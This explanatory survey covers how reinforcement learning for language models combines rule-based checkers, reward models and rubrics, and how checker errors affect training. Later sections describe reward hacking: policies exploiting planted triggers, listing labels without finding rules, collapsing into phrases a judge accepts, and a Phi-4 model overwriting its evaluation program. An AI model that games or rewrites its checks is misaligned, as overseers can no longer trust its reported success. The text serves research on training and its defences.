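A developer with both a checker and a reward model can combine them by adding their scores. *Tulu 3* tested this on school-level mathematics, and the resulting policy did worse than one trained on the checker's verdict alone. It didn't test the reward model alone. When the scores are added, a wrong answer with a high score from the reward model can get a higher total than a right answer with a low one.

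The reward model was still useful elsewhere in the same training. PPO uses a second network, the value network, to predict how much reward the policy will earn, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. Results were best when the value network started as a copy of a reward model trained on general preferences. In this role, the reward model's mistakes add noise to the updates but don't change the reward the policy is trained to maximize.

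Tao and colleagues combine the two scores so that the checker always has the last word. They divide the attempts at a problem into those that pass and those that fail, and rescale the reward model's scores within each group to a number u between 0 and 1. The combined reward is

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}1-b+2bu & \text{if the response passes}\\ -a+2au & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

When a and b are both 0.05, passing responses score between 0.95 and 1.05, and failing ones score between −0.05 and 0.05. Every passing response scores higher than every failing one, but the responses in a group of 16 failures no longer all get the same score.

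This combination beat either reward alone on average for each policy and training set. With Qwen3 and easily checked training problems, it reached 62.0% on the four benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the checker and 56.4% for the reward model. Part of the gain came from giving more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores varied widely, but the combination still reached 60.8% without that weighting. Grading the failures helped more than grading the passes, as one would expect if the main problem is groups in which every attempt fails. Using a reward model ten times larger made little difference.

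This protection is limited when every attempt at a problem fails. The direction of the update then depends entirely on the reward model, and GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation would scale even tiny differences in reward back up to full size. The policy could therefore still learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes on the hardest problems, although a response that does so never outscores one that passes.

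### Dividing the rewards by task

Another approach uses a checker for tasks that have one and a reward model for the rest. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this with online DPO and measured chat performance on Arena-Hard.

| Training | MATH500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.8% |
| Mathematics only, with the checker | 58.7% | 34.9% |
| Chat only, with the reward model | 35.0% | 50.4% |
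| Both together | 57.3% | 57.1% |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 61.2% |

Training on the chat reward alone made the model much worse at mathematics. These runs used different prompts as well as different rewards, so they don't show that the reward model caused the drop. A model trained on both together almost matched the mathematics specialist at mathematics and beat the chat specialist at chat, perhaps because chat benchmarks include some mathematics and code. But the chat specialist trained on only 1,000 prompts, while the combined run used 50,000 chat prompts as well as the mathematics, so the extra data may account for part of its lead. When the model was trained in stages, finishing with chat erased the gains in mathematics, but finishing with mathematics kept the gains in chat.

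Published training recipes make much the same division between checkable and open-ended tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rewards from rules or verifiers as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever possible and to keep learned rewards for open-ended qualities such as helpfulness. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, recent systems increasingly combine preference training, online reinforcement learning and verifier feedback in several stages. The released *Tulu 3* models are an early example. They were trained on preferences with DPO, then with rewards from a checker. At 8 billion parameters, the checker stage raised accuracy on school-level mathematics from 84.3% to 87.6% but lowered the average safety score from 87.2% to 85.5%.

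The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a preliminary version of its first widely used reasoning model, using only rules that checked the answer and the format of the response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's pass@1 on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. The paper's main text reports the exploitation as an observation and doesn't include a matched run trained with a reward model.

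For the final R1 model, DeepSeek did use learned rewards on general requests. It trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model, not human annotators, supplied the preferences. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for safety on responses labelled safe or unsafe. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used the checker's rewards for reasoning problems throughout. DeepSeek added the preference rewards only for the final 400 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

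## When the checker is wrong

The rules that DeepSeek chose over a reward model are also a substitute for the true reward. An answer key or a test suite can reject correct work, accept wrong work, or accept a right answer that the policy reached by bad reasoning. Whether the last is an error depends on what the developer wants. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that it counts as a false pass if the true reward includes valid reasoning.

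### How often checkers make mistakes

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common rule-based checkers on answers to mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's judgements as the standard. When a checker passed an answer, the answer was right more than 99% of the time, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder datasets. Such rules can fail when a correct answer has an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the key has "3 hours". False rejections were more common for stronger models, because these models solved problems with more complicated answers.

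*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 responses to 1,000 questions. Human annotators judged half of the responses correct. The table shows how often a rule-based checker and three language models agreed with the annotators when given the reference answer.

| Checker | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 83.6% | 72.0% | 19.4% | 8.6% |
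| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 65.8% | 63.6% | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 89.8% | 95.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 97.6% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 92.6% |

A checker that rejected everything would be right half the time, so the two lowest figures probably count as errors all the answers that the rules couldn't parse. One Llama 4 model's accuracy fell from 90% to 74% without the reference answer.

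Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. The best judge classified 72.6% of them correctly. Rejecting every response would have been almost as accurate, since 70.9% of them were wrong.

More recent audits show that the type of mistake depends on the kind of checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on competition mathematics in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same benchmark accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Software tests also tend to accept incorrect code. An automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may be a mistranslation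 of the original problem.

Right answers with bad reasoning are common. *FAPO* (2025) found that, before reinforcement learning, 20–40% of the responses with correct answers had flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such responses into six types, including one in which the model jumps to the right answer from steps that don't lead there. In the *FAPO* experiments, rewarding these responses helped the policy improve quickly at first but held it back later. Penalising them slowed early progress but improved the final result.

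### Errors that preserve the ranking

Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability a. The checker passes correct answers at a rate t and wrong answers at a rate f, whatever else the responses contain. Correct answers then contribute at to the expected score and wrong answers contribute (1 − a)f, which gives

$$\text{expected score}=f+a\,(t-f)$$

If the checker passes right answers at a higher rate (t) than wrong ones (f), a more accurate policy always gets a higher expected score. With t at 90% and f at 10%, a policy that is right 70% of the time scores 0.66 and one that is right 40% of the time scores 0.42. The checker's errors shrink the difference between them from 0.30 to 0.24 but don't reverse it. If t equals f, the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right, and if t is less than f, training favours wrong answers.

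This argument covers one prompt at a time. Across prompts, the ranking can change if the checker is better at some than at others. Suppose half the prompts are algebra and half are geometry, and the checker passes 90% of correct algebra answers, 40% of correct geometry answers, and no wrong answers. A policy that solves 90% of the algebra and 30% of the geometry scores 0.465. A policy that solves 50% of the algebra and 80% of the geometry is more accurate overall but scores only 0.385. A policy that solves everything still gets the highest score, so the problem arises only when the model can't improve on every prompt at once.

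With a KL penalty, checker errors that look harmless also make the optimal policy less accurate. If J is t − f, the expected reward is J times the true reward plus a constant, so the closed form gives the same policy as the true reward would with a penalty of β/J. For example, if the reference policy is right 10% of the time and β is 0.2, the optimal policy is right 94% of the time with a perfect checker and 58% when J is 0.5. A developer who knew J could undo this by multiplying β by J.

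Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how J affects GRPO without a KL penalty. In their simplest model, which groups all responses into right and wrong, accuracy changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{d\tau}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,a^2(1-a)^2$$

where τ is training time, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the checker's verdicts. Accuracy therefore rises towards 100% if J is positive, however small it is, and falls towards zero if J is negative. The title refers to this prediction that errors change the rate of learning but not its outcome.

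The experiment used 10,239 Python problems and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that started at about 12.8% accuracy. Training ran for two passes, with random errors added to the true test results.

| J | False passes | False rejections | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
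| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up.

At the same J, false passes did more damage than false rejections. The formula explains this for a weak policy. With 70% false rejections, passes are rare, σ is about 0.19 and J/σ is about 1.6. With 70% false passes, σ is about 0.44 and J/σ is about 0.7, so learning starts less than half as fast. (Near perfect accuracy, the same theory predicts the opposite.)

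The effect of checker errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups of attempts or individual attempts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on simple programming problems. When they reversed all the test results for a whole group at once, at error rates up to 20%, the average score stayed within 1 point of error-free training, although the confidence intervals allow losses of 3 or 4 points. Reversing results for individual attempts at a rate of only 10% lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Reversing a whole group's results reverses all its advantages, so with an error rate of p the average update is 1 − 2p times the correct one. Individual errors also distort the comparisons between attempts in the same group.

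In these experiments the random errors were new each time a prompt was revisited, so they tended to average out, whereas a wrong answer key produces the same wrong verdict every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found errors in 62% of 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected them. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

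### Errors that a policy can seek out

The ranking argument fails when the false-pass rate depends on how the policy writes. Suppose the policy that is right 40% of the time writes in a style that gets 80% of its wrong answers accepted. Its expected score is 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.84, compared with 0.66 for the policy that is right 70% of the time. Training would then favour the worse policy, even though the checker still passes each policy's correct answers more often than its wrong ones.

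Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in a checker for sums with decimals. Their models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the correct checker. In one test, the checker also passed any response containing the word "Certainly". Accuracy rose at first and then stalled, because once every response contained the word, every response got full marks. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to almost zero, because the model had learned to write code and make up the code's output instead of working through the sum.

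The outcome depended on how often the starting model used the trigger and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. Egashira and colleagues measured the quality of those responses by averaging the advantages that a perfect checker would give them. A common trigger led to collapse if it appeared in poor responses and to a plateau if it appeared in good ones. Rare triggers in poor responses usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

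The checker's initial error rate therefore poorly predicted the outcome. In another test, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. Allowing errors in only one direction removed half of the acceptable errors but made the trained policies worse, probably because it rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates.

Consistent false rejections did less harm. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. It could avoid these rejections while still answering correctly. A change of style would not help if a checker rejected every answer to a certain kind of problem.

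Using a perfect checker on one step in ten largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on half the steps. Even then, the policy usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. New attempts alone would not have helped, because a flawed checker repeats its error on each attempt.

Learned checkers have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues combined a rule-based checker with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that reviewed only the answers the rules had rejected. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and took 25.7% more training time. Fine-tuning the reviewer made it better at recognising correct answers in a fixed test set, but the policy trained with it reached only 55.6%, because the policy learned to write patterns that the reviewer wrongly accepted. Empty characters and garbled text fooled all the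 checkers that write out their reasoning first, but checkers that output only a verdict were more robust.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Policies have also found such loopholes without any planted trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models had to find a general rule but were graded only on the labels they predicted for particular examples. Models trained with checkers often listed the labels one by one without finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a separate test, 13 leading models using software tools exploited the grader in between 0% and 22.3% of their attempts.

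Training against a language-model judge can fail even more completely. In one run, 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as a single opening phrase that the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

The risk is greater when the policy can change the checker. A small Phi-4 model learned to overwrite the program that evaluated its code and did so in 99.9% of its attempts, while its true success rate was 1.2%. Developers can block such exploits by separating the policy from the checker. In one set of tool-use tasks, stricter graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the true success rate.

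Models don't always exploit loopholes in a checker. Training on the original, incomplete tests of a Python benchmark raised the training reward by 8 points through false passes, but accuracy on stricter held-out tests hardly changed. The share of false passes didn't grow over 800 steps.

### Better mathematics from random rewards

A wrong checker usually makes training worse, but Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model can improve even when the reward carries no information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500.

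| Response gets a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 points |
| its answer matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| its answer matches a chosen incorrect answer | 24.1 points |
| a virtual coin comes up heads | 21.4 points |
| it puts any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

The uninformative rewards nearly always failed on models outside the Qwen family. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Even with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, true rewards were clearly better on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

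Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with any of the rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more, at least at first. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's accuracy to 64.4% without any training, but it made the Llama and OLMo models worse.

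On average, random rewards push each response up as often as down, so they should not favour any habit. In its revised abstract, *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far updates can move a token's probability from its value when the policy wrote the response. Once a token's probability exceeds the upper limit, rewarded responses no longer push it up, but penalised ones still push it down. With a limit of 20%, a token that started at 90% would have an upper limit of 108%, which it can't exceed, so this restraint affects only less likely tokens. The policy therefore drifts towards what it already tends to write. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy could rise or fall by chance from run to run.

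*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds the clipping effect too small to provide a learning signal and reports gains on models outside the Qwen family. Qwen may also have seen the test problems during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that uninformative rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers.

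Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the baselines in *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers, which reported lower scores for their starting models than official or standardised evaluations did. Some of the gains might therefore come from learning the expected answer format, and better prompts and settings could produce those gains without training.

The result for incorrect answers has a separate problem. Zhu and Kang checked the labels that were supposed to be incorrect and removed the 16.4% they found to be correct. Training on the remaining labels gave 9% lower accuracy on MATH-500 than training on clean data, and about the same accuracy as rewarding format alone. This doesn't affect the random-reward result, which used no labels.

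Random rewards can also improve a model outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts with a mathematics instruction followed by random tokens instead of a question. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on random tokens without the instruction gave a sharply different result, so the instruction seems to have brought out an ability the model already had.

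A gain after training with a checker therefore doesn't prove that the truth of the reward caused it. Comparison with a matching run on random rewards gives a better estimate of how much the truth contributed. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, true rewards raised the score by 7.7 points more than random ones did, about a quarter of the total gain. Few results include this control, and 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model. Tao and colleagues' near-tie between a checker and a reward model might also partly reflect gains that don't depend on true rewards. However, one of their Qwen runs got slightly worse with an unreliable checker, so the reward clearly mattered there.

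### Rewards where no checker exists

No program can check whether medical advice is complete or an essay is persuasive. For such tasks, developers can write a rubric for each prompt that lists criteria such as "tells the patient to see a doctor if the fever lasts". A language model then decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is often a weighted average of those decisions.

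A rubric falls between a checker and a reward model fitted to preferences. Like an answer key, it gives the scorer information about the particular prompt. But a language model still has to apply it, and meeting every criterion doesn't guarantee a good response.

| Reward | Guidance for each prompt | What scores the response |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | reference answer or tests | a fixed program |
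| Judge with a reference | reference answer | a language model |
| Rubric | list of criteria | a language model |
| Reward model | none | a network fitted to comparisons |

The criteria and the judge can both be wrong, and a better judge can't make up for criteria that leave out something important. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and rejected 6.8% of met ones on medical prompts. On science prompts, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. As training on the medical rubrics continued, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, there was no such trend. Yet when other judges compared whole responses without the rubric, they still preferred the starting model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts.

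A rubric's quality also depends on what its author knows. Rubrics written with a reference answer produced a score of 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without one. As with other checkers, policies can exploit a judge's biases. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps.

Splitting a judgement into criteria can still help. In another study, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test of preferences, but policies trained with it performed better.

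A cheaper option for problems with short answers is to reward agreement with the policy's own majority answer. This can work at first even when most majority answers are wrong. In one experiment, only 37% of majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched one another and so most correctly received zero. As training makes the policy more uniform, however, its wrong answers start to match one another and get rewarded. In another run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

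Outside labels for some of the problems can prevent this collapse. In one study, true labels for 20% of the problems were enough when the researchers selected those problems deliberately, but not when they selected them at random.
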